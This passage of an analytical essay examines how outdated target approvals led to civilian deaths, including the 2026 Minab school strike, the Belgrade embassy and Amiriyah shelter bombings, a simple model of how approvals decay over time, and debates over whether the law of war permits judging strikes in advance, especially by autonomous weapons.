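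This undercounting could distort the comparison in either direction. Friendly troops near an improvised strike may see the bodies afterwards, while a planned strike deep in enemy territory leaves only video. Planners who predicted no deaths may also be slow to accept reports of any. After the January 2017 strike in Mosul, the assessors had 82 seconds of footage, which showed no dead civilians, and they dismissed the report of civilian deaths. In September 2020, after years of inquiries from the Times, the Pentagon accepted that the strike had killed civilians. On the other hand, reporters and aid groups may reach a village after a notorious firefight but never hear about a little-noticed strike on a lone house, whether it was planned or improvised.

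### What a fair comparison would need

To isolate the effect of deliberation, researchers would have to compare strikes that differed only in the time and attention they received beforehand. They would need to record the type of target, how many people lived around it, whether troops were in danger, which weapon the crew used, and how long analysts had watched. They should also start from proposed strikes, including those that never happened. If staff drop 40 of 100 proposals because they find families inside, deliberation has spared those families, and a study of completed strikes alone would miss that effect.

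Then someone would have to visit a random sample of the sites, whether or not anyone had reported deaths there. To tell a rate of one in five from one in ten with the usual statistical confidence, investigators would need about 200 sites of each kind, for a total roughly four times Khan's 103. This would be expensive and in some places too dangerous, but a military that controls the ground afterwards could do it.

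Researchers could get approximate answers more easily in two ways. When a commander restricts one kind of strike in one region, researchers can compare the change there with the change in similar regions without the restriction. They could also give teams of analysts old footage of targets that investigators later identified, allow some teams five minutes and others a day, and count the errors. This exercise would show whether extra time helps people tell a family home from a headquarters, but it would probably understate the benefit of deciding in a calm office because it leaves out fear and fatigue.

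Much of the material for such work already exists. The files that Khan obtained often contain the estimate made before the strike, the video and the chat logs. But the forms have no boxes for the causes of an error, and one researcher on the 2018 review told the Times that almost all of his findings from analysing the files together had been cut from the report. McNerney and colleagues recommended a standard reporting process and better data systems. These would make the comparison possible.

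### Whether later wars fit the pattern

Some later evidence fits the Afghan pattern well. On 22 June 2025 American forces struck three Iranian nuclear sites, a target set about as carefully prepared as any, and Central Command assessed that no civilians had died. The *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), reports this alongside a much worse record in Yemen, where three airstrikes in April 2025 caused all of the year's acknowledged civilian deaths.

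One of those strikes hit the port of Ras Isa, killing 80 civilians and injuring 171. The department doesn't classify the strikes as planned or improvised, but a port is a fixed place that staff can study at length. The year's total of 153 deaths is uncertain because the department's table lists 68 killed and 47 injured in the strike near Saada, while its text reverses those figures. If the text is right, the total was 132. Fifteen other incidents in Yemen were still under review in February 2026, and nobody from the units involved had visited the three sites or interviewed witnesses. The probable American strike on the school at Minab is another case in which advance work didn't protect civilians.

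The war in Gaza suggests that planning, even with perfect intelligence, does not prevent civilian deaths that the rules allow. McNeal's finding that commanders knowingly accepted civilian deaths in only 8 percent of strikes that harmed civilians comes from American operations, where a forecast of civilian deaths could send a strike up to the secretary of defense. Under the Israeli order of October 2023, which allowed up to 20 civilian deaths per strike, an officer could spend a week on a target, correctly forecast 15 deaths, and still have permission to go ahead.

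## What happens when the facts change after approval?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that US Navy ships fire and that no other country in the war is known to operate. The building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the American target database still listed it as part of the base.

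Counts of the dead differ. A March NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilians killed. Iranian health officials cited by ProPublica also put the toll above 165, with nearly 100 wounded. An April letter from senators to Hegseth, posted by the Office of Senator Luján (2026), gave 175 children and teachers. Cohen's July CNN story, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media reports of 168 children and 14 adults killed. *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays a count from Iran's Press TV of 168 dead, 123 of them children aged seven to twelve. Someone probably mistook a total of 168 for the number of children, since The Decoder also puts the number of children killed at about 120.

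### How part of a base became a school

Reporters used satellite images to piece together the site's history. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the building hadn't always been a school, though it isn't clear when the school opened. A Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the later changes. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes the earliest image.

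| When | What changed |
| --- | --- |
| 2013 | The building and the base share one compound |
| Between 2013 and 2016 | A fence goes up between them |
| Mid-2015 to early 2016 | Separate entrances appear |
| By 2017 | Google Earth shows an outdoor play area |
| 2019 | An American analyst notices the changes |
| 2022 | New walls separate a medical clinic from the buildings around it |
| 28 February 2026 | The missile strike |

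The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the Americans used seven-year-old imagery. If so, the imagery dates from about 2019, when the fence and separate entrances had been there for at least three years and the play area for about two. It should have shown a building cut off from the base, with somewhere for children to play, so the age of the imagery can't be the whole explanation. The building's label was older than the imagery, and anyone who checked only that the building was still standing would have had no reason to change it.

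### Two warnings

The analyst who noticed the changes recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. According to the Los Angeles Times, whose reporting The Decoder summarises, nobody had linked that tool to the official database from which the US military develops targets. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it either. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, flagged long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

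Staff later reviewed the Minab building several times and never updated its entry, so repeated review does not guarantee that an old approval is still safe. Revalidation means checking again that an approved target is still lawful, and it only works if the person checking can learn something that the person who built the file didn't know.

Three sources told CNN that senior officers also received a more general warning, in messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as Common Dreams relays. The officers added the targets to the strike list anyway. Two of the sources said the reason was "expediency", because the officers didn't want to hold up the lists at the start of the war. The sources are anonymous and the Pentagon hasn't published its own account, so this may be incomplete, but it fits reporters' other findings.

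Neither warning was much use without the other. The analyst's note concerned this building, but it was in a system that target planners didn't consult. The warning that reached commanders covered a large part of the list and didn't show which entries were wrong. A commander under pressure could easily dismiss a flag on hundreds of files as routine.

That doesn't excuse the decision. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers, called it "inexcusable", given that much of the intelligence was more than a decade old. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Speed matters much less when the target is a building than when it is a launcher that may drive off. The commanders could have struck the launchers and runways on day one and held back the old target-list entries in towns for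 a few days. They might have lost some surprise, since people and equipment can leave a base, but that loss would have been small compared with the risk.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) similarly treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, though whether the strike was unlawful is a further question.

### Fewer people to check

The Intercept (2026) reported in July that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the Pentagon's office for this kind of problem, went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, and still had nine. Officials said the Pentagon also prevents those nine from investigating major incidents such as Minab. In May, The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026) described findings by the Pentagon's watchdog that the department hadn't fully implemented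 any of the measures it was required to take to reduce civilian harm.

Wes Bryant, a senior adviser at the centre, had been a targeting specialist in special operations. ProPublica reports that his supervisor was a veteran strike-team targeter who had also investigated war crimes for the United Nations.

The cuts can't explain why the analyst's note led to nothing in 2019 or why later reviewers didn't change the entry, because most of that happened before the cuts. A US official told Cohen that the failures behind the strike went back years and involved several layers. A former Pentagon official told TribLive that people there already knew the no-strike list was out of date, and that updates stopped under Hegseth. Tim Hawkins, a spokesman for Central Command, denied reports that the command had only one person working on civilian protection, but gave no further details.

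The cuts probably mattered most for the no-strike list. If someone had entered a school at that location, a routine comparison would have shown a conflict with the target database, even if nobody had noticed that the building was no longer naval. It's impossible to say whether a centre with 40 staff and a whole country's schools to enter would have added the one in Minab in time. But the cuts removed one of the few checks that didn't depend on the faulty record.

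### What software contributed

Many people at first blamed artificial intelligence for the deadly strike on a school in Iran. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven system to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how far the military had used AI in the strikes. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports from its own sources that people, not AI, made the error.

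On the public evidence, Semafor is right about the origin of the mistake. People entered the label, failed to correct it and approved the list. Nobody has shown that Maven or the Claude model inside it proposed the school as a target. If the software did, the most likely reason is that the record described a naval facility, and a human planner using that record might have done the same.

The software could still have made the mistake more likely to kill someone. Planners who can reach only 40 targets a day may leave out a minor building on the edge of a base. When they can reach thousands in the first days, they leave out few targets, and the old entries get used. Semafor raises a similar worry, that automation could make deadly errors at scale. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer calls the danger familiar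 in semi-autonomous warfare.

Software might also have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times that a program could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. The play area at Minab had been visible on Google Earth for about nine years. This check would cost little and wouldn't need advanced AI. It would miss places that public maps leave out, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school, so an anomaly would only be a reason for someone to look again.

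### The investigation

After a strike, the US military normally runs a "battle damage assessment" in three stages. In the first two, analysts check basics such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. In the third, analysts who usually come from the Defense Intelligence Agency review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen reports that staff finished the first two stages on Minab within a week, and that the results indicated American responsibility. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, an omission his sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

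A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage, but one of the sources said that both could have gone ahead at once. Sources also said that Pentagon leaders feared a repeat of 2025, when a third-stage assessment of the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted President Trump's claims and the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency later lost his job.

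The general submitted a report to Central Command in April, according to members of Congress, and the command has kept it since. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported in July that lawmakers had publicly called for its release. The Associated Press (2026) noted the same month that the administration hadn't directly accepted blame. Trump told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." He conceded that old intelligence might have led to the strike, but suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments could be AI-generated.

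The Pentagon doesn't appear to have released the findings as of early December 2026. Pressure now comes mostly from Iran. Its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in September that he would raise the children's deaths at the UN General Assembly, according to CNN's *Iranian president will talk about a deadly school strike* (2026). In November the Iranian government submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026) by Press TV, the state broadcaster.

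The delay affects the choice of later targets as well as accountability for this strike. Cohen's sources said that Central Command "locked down" what investigators learned from interviewing the people involved, letting only a handful of officers see it while American forces were still striking Iran. If one label was wrong because a note was stored in an unconnected tool, others may be wrong for the same reason, and the officers choosing the next targets need to know that.

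### An embassy and a shelter

In their letter, the senators called Minab probably the deadliest incident for children that American forces had caused since 1991. US aircraft bombed the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad in February of that year, and an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Both strikes were planned, but neither went wrong in the way Minab did.

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, a B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The planners meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency about 300 metres away. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the error to a House committee that July. The CIA had nominated the target, which it rarely did. An officer had the procurement agency's street address and estimated its position by comparing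 house numbers on nearby streets. This method gives only a rough location, and the officer identified the embassy by mistake.

Reviewers then checked the location against databases that still listed the embassy at its old address, although it had moved in 1996. So the target was wrong from the first day, and the outdated databases failed to expose the mistake. Rechecking the file every month would not have caught it unless someone had used a different source. American diplomats knew the new building, but nobody had passed on its location.

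The crew were flying at night and at high altitude, so they couldn't have caught the error, and the bombs hit the coordinates they had. Tenet said that an intelligence officer had doubted whether the building was the procurement agency and had phoned the military task force in Naples about it. The officer didn't know it was an embassy, and the doubt didn't lead anyone to stop the mission. China rejected the American explanation, and The Observer reported in October 1999 that NATO had hit the embassy on purpose, which the US and British governments denied.

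Before dawn on 13 February 1991, two F-117 aircraft each dropped a laser-guided bomb on the Amiriyah shelter, killing more than 400 people by Iraq's count. American planners knew that Iraq had built it as a civil defence shelter during its war with Iran, but they believed the government had since made it a command post, citing radio signals, camouflage and military vehicles. Iraq denied that it was a command post. American officials said they hadn't known that families slept there.

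The check on who used the building and when failed here. Even if the planners were right about the command post, they lacked the fact that mattered most for judging proportionality. Observers watching the entrance for an evening could probably have supplied it. The pilot could hold his bomb or steer it away until seconds before impact, but he could not tell who used the building by looking at its concrete roof through an infrared camera.

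The planners also had a problem that no peacetime review could have solved, because the bombing itself led families to go to the shelter and so changed the facts on which the approval was based.

| Strike | What was wrong | Advance check that failed | Could anyone have caught it at the moment of the strike? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amiriyah, 1991 | Families were sleeping inside | Watching who used the building | Not the pilots, who saw only a roof |
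| Belgrade, 1999 | The location was another building's | Fixing the location, then comparing it with the no-strike data | Not the crew; one officer had doubts but couldn't get the strike stopped |
| Minab, 2026 | The building had become a school | Revalidation | Not from the ship; someone with live video might have seen children |

### How quickly approvals go out of date

Suppose an approval rests on a fact that has a constant chance of changing, at a rate of r per year. If we divide t years into n short steps, the fact survives one step with probability 1 − rt/n, and all of them with probability (1 − rt/n)^n. As the steps get shorter, this approaches e^(−rt), which is the probability that the approval still holds after t years.

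Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of buildings change use each year and that a command starts a war with 1,000 target approvals that are seven years old. Each approval still holds with probability e^(−0.07), or about 93.2 percent, so about 68 are out of date. If a final check catches nine in ten of those, about 7 strikes still go ahead on outdated information.

The answer depends heavily on the rate, which is hard to know:

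| Buildings that change use each year | Out of date after 1 year | After 7 years | After 15 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 5 of 1,000 | 34 | 72 |
| 1% | 10 | 68 | 139 |
| 2% | 20 | 131 | 259 |

If 1 percent of approvals become wrong each year, a seven-year-old approval is still 93 percent likely to be right, so an officer who checks one at random will usually find no error. The problem shows up only across the whole list, which may be part of why warnings about old data are easy to bypass.

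Different facts also change at very different speeds. The next table applies the same formula to three facts about one house:

| Fact | Assumed rate of change | Still true after 10 minutes | After 1 day | After 60 days | After 7 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the building is | 1% a year | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 93% |
| Who lives there | 20% a year | 100% | 99.9% | 97% | 25% |
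| Who is inside right now | Once every two hours | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Staff can therefore establish what a building is months ahead, as long as they check again at some point, but they can't establish who will be inside. A 60-day approval is reasonable for the first two rows of the table but provides no information about the third.

The zeros are a little too harsh, because people have habits. Someone who left at eight in the morning may be back at six every evening, so analysts can learn something about next Tuesday from a week of observation. Such regular habits made the Minab error so lethal. Anyone who knew the building was a school would have known that children would be there on a school morning. The planners were wrong about who would be inside, which can change by the hour, because they were wrong about the building's use, which changes slowly.

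The constant rate is the model's weakest assumption. A government that expects a war moves its staff and equipment out of obvious targets, and civilians move into basements and shelters, so facts change fastest in the weeks when planners are busiest. Errors like the one in Belgrade don't depend on time. If 10 of the 1,000 approvals were wrong when someone signed them, they will still be wrong after seven years, on top of the roughly 67 that went out of date.

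### What revalidation and a power to abort each repair

Revalidation solves the problem of facts that change slowly. If 1 percent of approvals go out of date each year and analysts correctly recheck the whole list a month before the war, only about one approval in 1,000 will be out of date by the first strike. At two hours per target, rechecking 1,000 targets takes 2,000 hours, or one 40-hour week for 50 people. If 300 of the targets are in or next to towns, rechecking only those takes 15 people the same week. That isn't a lot for a military that had time to prepare for this war, so "expediency" is a poor reason for skipping the work.

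But more reviews help only if they're independent. If each review catches half of the outdated entries, three independent reviews cut 68 outdated entries to between 8 and 9. If all three rely on the same label and so miss the same entries, 34 remain however many times the staff repeat the review. Minab looks like the second case. One review using school registers or commercial maps would probably have helped more than several using the target file.

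The power to abort a strike helps mostly when facts change quickly, such as when a bus pulls up beside the building. Like the crew's freedom to refuse in the launcher case, it depends on a clear view and enough time. The Amiriyah pilots could stop the weapon but had no way to see the civilians inside the shelter. A Tomahawk has no crew to look at the target. Newer versions can be retargeted in flight, so someone could perhaps have diverted the missile from Minab, but only if they had a reason to.

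The "nine in ten" in the example is therefore too optimistic. If 600 of the 1,000 weapons are cruise missiles that nobody watches on the way to the target, and the final check works only for the other 400, the check removes about 24 of the 68 bad strikes and leaves about 43. A command that relies on missiles needs better revalidation than one that relies on pilots, because hardly anyone can correct the list later.

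Abort checks also stop some strikes that should go ahead. Suppose a check stops 90 percent of the bad strikes and wrongly cancels 2 percent of the good ones. Across all 1,000 strikes, the command avoids 61 bad ones and cancels 19 good ones. If the target is a building, the command can usually strike it later. If it is a launcher about to drive away, there may not be another chance, so a commander could reasonably require stronger evidence before aborting.

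Crews tend to trust an approved target more than one they've just found, which weakens their own check on the target in the cases where it is most useful. A pilot who sees a playground next to an approved naval building may assume that the analysts knew about it. Commanders can counter this by telling the crew when the target was last confirmed and why it was approved, so that it knows which observations should stop the attack. A label such as "Naval headquarters, last confirmed 2013" would give the pilot grounds to call back and check.

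At Minab, it would probably have helped most to keep each target with an outdated file off the list until a named officer confirmed it. The Joint Chiefs already want targets removed from a list when the intelligence on them passes the command's age limit, but according to CNN's sources, the files carried a warning that commanders could override. If confirmation had been required, a staff too busy at the start of the war to check the building's file would have left it off the list, and the missile would have gone somewhere else.

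## Does the law of war allow the judgement to be made in advance?

All advance approval assumes that the law lets people make some of their judgements before the strike. The main treaty on the question, the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, sets no deadline for any judgement. It gives some duties to planners and ties others to the circumstances at the time, so lawyers on both sides of the disagreement about timing can quote it.

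| Article | What it provides | Bearing on timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 49(1) | Attacks are acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence | Gives no start or end point |
| 51(5)(a) | No bombardment that treats separate military objectives in a town as one | Limits how much one approval may cover |
| 51(5)(b) | No attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive | Calls for a forecast |
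| 52(2) | An object is a military objective only if attacking it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time" | A target can stop being one |
| 57(1) | Constant care to spare civilians | Runs through the whole operation |
| 57(2)(a) | "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm | Starts before the attack |
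| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it is unlawful | Runs for as long as anyone can still stop it |

At the drafting conference, Switzerland and Austria thought that only high commands could bear the duties in Article 57(2). Most states now disagree. Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, cites the British manual, under which responsibility extends from commanders-in-chief down to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. A person shares the responsibility if they have any discretion over how to attack. In the launcher case, that includes the commander who set the limits the day before and probably the crew.

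The duty to cancel has its own paragraph. A commentary on the 1973 draft explained that people who launch an attack need a separate duty because the planners' observations may have been partly wrong, or circumstances may have changed profoundly since. The drafters therefore expected some approvals to go out of date. A speaker in IIHL (2021), the record of a round table at the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, described precautions as a continuous obligation that usually lasts until the attack and sometimes through it, and that falls on whoever has the authority and the practical ability to act.

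The words "everything feasible" were a compromise. One version of the 1973 draft said that planners "shall ensure" that their targets are military, and Britain objected that this was an unrealistic absolute duty. The conference instead required planners to do what is practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. A planner who made the feasible checks has therefore met the duty to verify, and one who skipped them has broken it, whether or not the strike hit the right building.

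### Who the treaty binds

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not. Customary law binds those countries instead. It grows out of what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. Lawyers widely accept that the main precautions, including the duties to verify and to cancel, are part of customary law.

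The difference matters less because the United States accepts the duty to take feasible precautions. The first precaution in its law of war manual is a review of the accuracy and reliability of the information behind a target. But customary law has no single text, so states that rely on it have more room to argue about details, such as the presumption that an object is civilian when there is doubt. None of the three main countries in the 2026 war on Iran had joined the Protocol, so a legal case about the Minab school has to rest on customary law.

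### One approval for a whole town

Article 51(5)(a) limits how far a commander can save time by approving a larger target. Suppose a town has a launcher in one yard and an ammunition store 800 metres away, with homes in between. Both are lawful targets, and a commander may approve a strike on each. Shelling the whole strip as one target would be unlawful, however valuable the launcher and the store are.

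The ban covers only bombardment of places where civilians are concentrated, and only when the objectives there are "clearly separated and distinct". The treaty sets no minimum distance between them. The ban doesn't outlaw kill boxes, since crews inside a box are supposed to attack vehicles one at a time, and most boxes lie over open country. A crew that bombed the streets between the vehicles in a town would violate the ban.

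Judges have also refused to accept the character of an area as a substitute for a judgement about a target. Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, defended attacks on the city by pointing to the zones where they took place. In 2009 the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected this and held that a court must look at who was targeted in each incident. That reasoning counts against any free-fire zone where people are treated as enemies simply for being there.

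### What counts as an attack

Most of these duties apply to an "attack", so it matters how many attacks a commander has launched and when each began. Suppose a commander launches a hypothetical weapon at 13:00 to search a valley for launchers. The weapon can fire several munitions. It hits one launcher at 13:40, another at 14:08, and a third at 14:30 with two munitions.

| What counts as an attack | Number of attacks | When they begin |
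| --- | --- | --- |
| The launch of the weapon | 1 | 13:00 |
| Each target, counted from activation | 3 | All at 13:00 |
| Each target, counted from its selection by the weapon | 3 | Shortly before 13:40, 14:08 and 14:30 |
| Each shot | 4 | At each firing |

If the launch is the attack, one judgement at 13:00 may cover everything, but if each selection of a target is an attack, somebody has to judge three times, and there may be nobody watching by 14:08. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, gives an example in which the same events amount to 13 attacks if counted by shots or 8 if counted by targets. The institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* summarises his view: broad definitions of an attack permit extensive autonomous activity, and very narrow ones could rule out autonomous weapons altogether. He favours a definition in between.

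Whether strikes count as one attack or several can also change the result. Suppose ten weapons destroy ten launchers. Nine strikes kill nobody, and the tenth kills 12 civilians at a bus stop beside a launcher that had already run out of missiles. If the ten strikes are judged as a single attack, it destroyed ten launchers and killed 12 civilians, which a commander in a major war might well find acceptable. Judged separately, the tenth strike killed 12 civilians for almost no military gain.

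Many states, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States, hold that a commander may weigh the military advantage of an attack as a whole. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts this within limits. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of loitering weapons sent against enemy radars as part of one assault on an air defence system. The commander may consider what each radar's loss adds to that assault. Strikes without such a connection need separate assessments, and the whole attack must be a finite event with defined limits.

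The ICRC also takes an unusual view of when an attack begins. It counts each target that an autonomous weapon selects and engages as a separate attack, but holds that each of these attacks begins when a person activates the weapon. It cites a treaty on mines that applies several of the usual rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay the mine. On this view, the commander in the valley launched three attacks at 13:00, before anyone knew where two of the launchers were.

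### The case for judging early

Several American scholars think the law can accommodate early judgement. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Article 57 puts its main duties on people who plan or decide, and planning comes before the attack.
2. Those people have to take feasible steps and reach a reasonable decision. They don't have to guarantee the outcome.
3. No article fixes an interval between the decision and the impact. A cruise missile can fly for an hour after the last human decision, and lawyers don't consider it unlawful for that reason.
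4. A commander who reasonably concludes at launch that a weapon will hit only lawful targets, without excessive harm, has therefore made the judgement that the law requires.

In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher stress that people set an autonomous weapon's limits, including what it may attack and where, before it starts searching. They argue that even a weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian can be lawful in an empty desert or far out at sea. They compare it to the Scud, an inaccurate missile that Iraq fired in 1991. Iraq could lawfully have fired Scuds at troops in the desert, but not at cities. On this view, the commander's early judgement about the place replaces much of the judgement about the target that would be needed elsewhere.

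Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor and retired army lawyer, argues that once a machine takes over decisions that soldiers used to make, commanders must get much of their confidence from how the state developed and tested it. Eric Jensen, another American law professor, argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require people to do it, so a machine may do it if it can do it as well as they can.

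Planners do make judgements early, but that does not show that judgement can end at launch. Article 57 also contains a duty to cancel attacks, which would have little purpose if a good judgement at launch were always enough. The comparison with cruise missiles is also limited, because a commander who launches one has chosen a particular building and can study it, while the commander of a searching weapon has to predict which objects it will find.

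### The case for judging late

The opposing argument starts from the facts that the law asks people to weigh:

1. Whether something is a military objective depends on the circumstances at the time, and the expected harm depends on who is near it. Both can change after launch.
2. Weighing civilian lives against military gain takes human judgement, which nobody can reduce to a formula.
3. Once an autonomous weapon is searching, no person makes that judgement about the particular target.
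4. A person must therefore judge close to the time and place of the strike, or restrict the weapon so tightly that nothing important can change in between.

The campaign group Article 36 argued to a UN meeting in Geneva that machines don't make legal judgements, and that people must apply the basic rules attack by attack (*Possible challenges to IHL due to increasing degrees of autonomy*, 2015). IHL is international humanitarian law, another name for the law of war. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, whom Sari cites, go further and conclude that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they can't exercise the discretion that the law requires.

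The ICRC wants commanders to assess every possible strike when they activate an autonomous weapon, across the whole area and period of its search, and to allow for any change they can reasonably foresee. It doesn't require a person to be involved at the moment of the strike, although people often attribute that view to it. Because commanders can't assess every strike in advance in a busy and changing place, it wants tight limits on targets, area, duration and the number of strikes, and a way to intervene or shut the weapon off. It would confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, because a civilian object that troops are using, such as a borrowed lorry, may return to civilian use within hours.

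The ICRC's wording is stricter than the treaty's in one respect. The ICRC wants users to "ensure" that all possible strikes comply, whereas the drafters of Article 57 rejected "shall ensure" and required only what is feasible. The allowance for foreseeable change reduces this difference but does not quite remove it. The ICRC recognises that states disagree about what the existing rules require, and it proposes a new treaty partly for that reason. Its proposed ban on using these weapons anywhere near civilians is therefore best read as a recommendation, since the Protocol contains no such general ban.

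The law on mines gives some support to both sides of the debate. Soldiers who lay an anti-vehicle mine decide on an explosion that may come weeks later, and the law permits this. But states have accepted such early judgement only with added rules on fencing, monitoring and limited lifespans, and most have banned mines that a person sets off.

### A duty that continues after launch

Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, breaks the duty to verify into four parts:

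- gathering information about a possible target
- judging how reliable the information is
- deciding whether the thing is a lawful target
- confirming that the object about to be hit is the one the first three judgements concern

The last of these, which he calls individuation, cannot be done until there is an object. His example is a mobile rocket launcher. A commander can establish on Monday that launchers of this type are military objectives, but that does not establish whether an object a sensor detects on Tuesday is a launcher or a lorry. He points out that Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked", not to kinds of objective, and that national manuals and court judgments follow the same approach.

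He concludes that if the weapon chooses the target, nobody can finish verifying it at launch. The same goes for proportionality, since a commander can't weigh the harm around a target that nobody has found. He disagrees here with the ICRC, which places the whole assessment at activation. He also thinks the ICRC's position, that only people may make the legal judgements, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, because some of those judgements can't be made until the weapon has found something. Neither the ICRC nor most states believe that all such weapons are unlawful.

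His solution is to let machines do part of the verifying when they can do it well enough. He argues that nothing in the text forbids this, but that a commander must use people instead if that is feasible and more reliable, other things being equal. His lower-risk example is the Harpy drone. People decide that hostile air defence radars are lawful targets and load a library of their signals, and the drone confirms a match by detecting the emission that makes the radar a target. If the emission stops, the drone breaks off the attack. A weapon that recognises vehicles from camera images is riskier because it relies on features such as shape, which are only proxies for what makes the vehicle a lawful target.

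Sari's objection to the ICRC works if its premises are as absolute as he takes them to be. The ICRC could reply that in a desert with no civilians, a commander who approves every possible strike has in effect judged each one, because the judgement would be the same for any tank the weapon might find. Sari would still say that no one has confirmed the object is a tank. That seems correct, but it matters much less where there is nothing else to hit, so his argument is strongest where the ICRC wouldn't allow the weapon anyway.

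### The launcher under each reading

Both readings permit the original launcher strike in principle, because an operator looks at the object and its surroundings just before the strike. The limit on civilian harm set the day before can still be a problem, because two expected deaths would fall within a limit of three but could be excessive if, for example, the launcher had fired its last missile an hour earlier.

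If a cloud hides the launcher, the law probably also requires the operator to identify it again. Norway's manual requires this when soldiers lose sight of a person, and the same reasoning applies to a vehicle that looks like others on the road.

The commander could instead replace the operator with a weapon, launched at 13:30, that searches the valley for an hour. If its software gives a false alarm for one lorry in 200, like the searching weapon in the kill box, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among n lorries is 1 − 0.995^n. That is about 1 percent with two lorries on the road and about 18 percent with 40.

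| Reading | 40 lorries expected | 2 lorries expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early judgement is enough | Hard to defend as reasonable | Probably lawful, if the commander checked the traffic |
| ICRC | Indiscriminate, because lorries could foreseeably trigger a strike | Doubtful under existing law, and ruled out by its proposed treaty |
| Sari | Depends on whether the weapon, or a person watching its images, can verify well enough | The same question, with fewer chances to go wrong |

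On the busy road, the readings mostly agree that a sensible commander wouldn't launch. They disagree about the nearly empty road. People who accept early judgement can say that human crews also make mistakes, and can agree with Schmitt and Thurnher that the law can't hold a machine to a higher standard than a person. The ICRC can answer that a crew would have had a chance to recognise what a particular lorry was.

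Sari lists three ways a weapon can deal with civilians who appear after launch. It can send its images to a person, which takes time. It can weigh the harm on its own, which he and most others think current software can't do. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects civilians or civilian objects that a strike might harm. Breaking off is the safest of these, but on a road with regular traffic the weapon might never fire.

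### The reasonable commander

Whichever reading is correct, courts judge the decision by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, not by what investigators learned later. A much-cited case concerns Lothar Rendulic, a German general who destroyed homes across northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. They didn't, but in 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because it judged his decision by the situation as it had honestly appeared to him.

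Later courts have put more weight on whether the belief was reasonable. In the 2019 appeal of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, the judges asked whether someone in the attacker's position, with the information available, could reasonably have believed that the object was helping the enemy's military action. Countries differ on how sure the attacker must be. According to Sari, Norway's manual requires the target to be more likely than not lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires a good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation. Sari thinks a single threshold is a mistake, because the right level of certainty depends on what the strike would gain and how much harm an error would do.

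"Information available" covers more than the file. When Britain joined the Protocol, it declared that commanders decide on an assessment of information from all sources reasonably available to them. The duty to do everything feasible then requires them to use those sources. A commander's belief must therefore be reasonable given the file, and it must also be reasonable to rely on the file alone. Otherwise a commander could meet the standard by deliberately avoiding other information.

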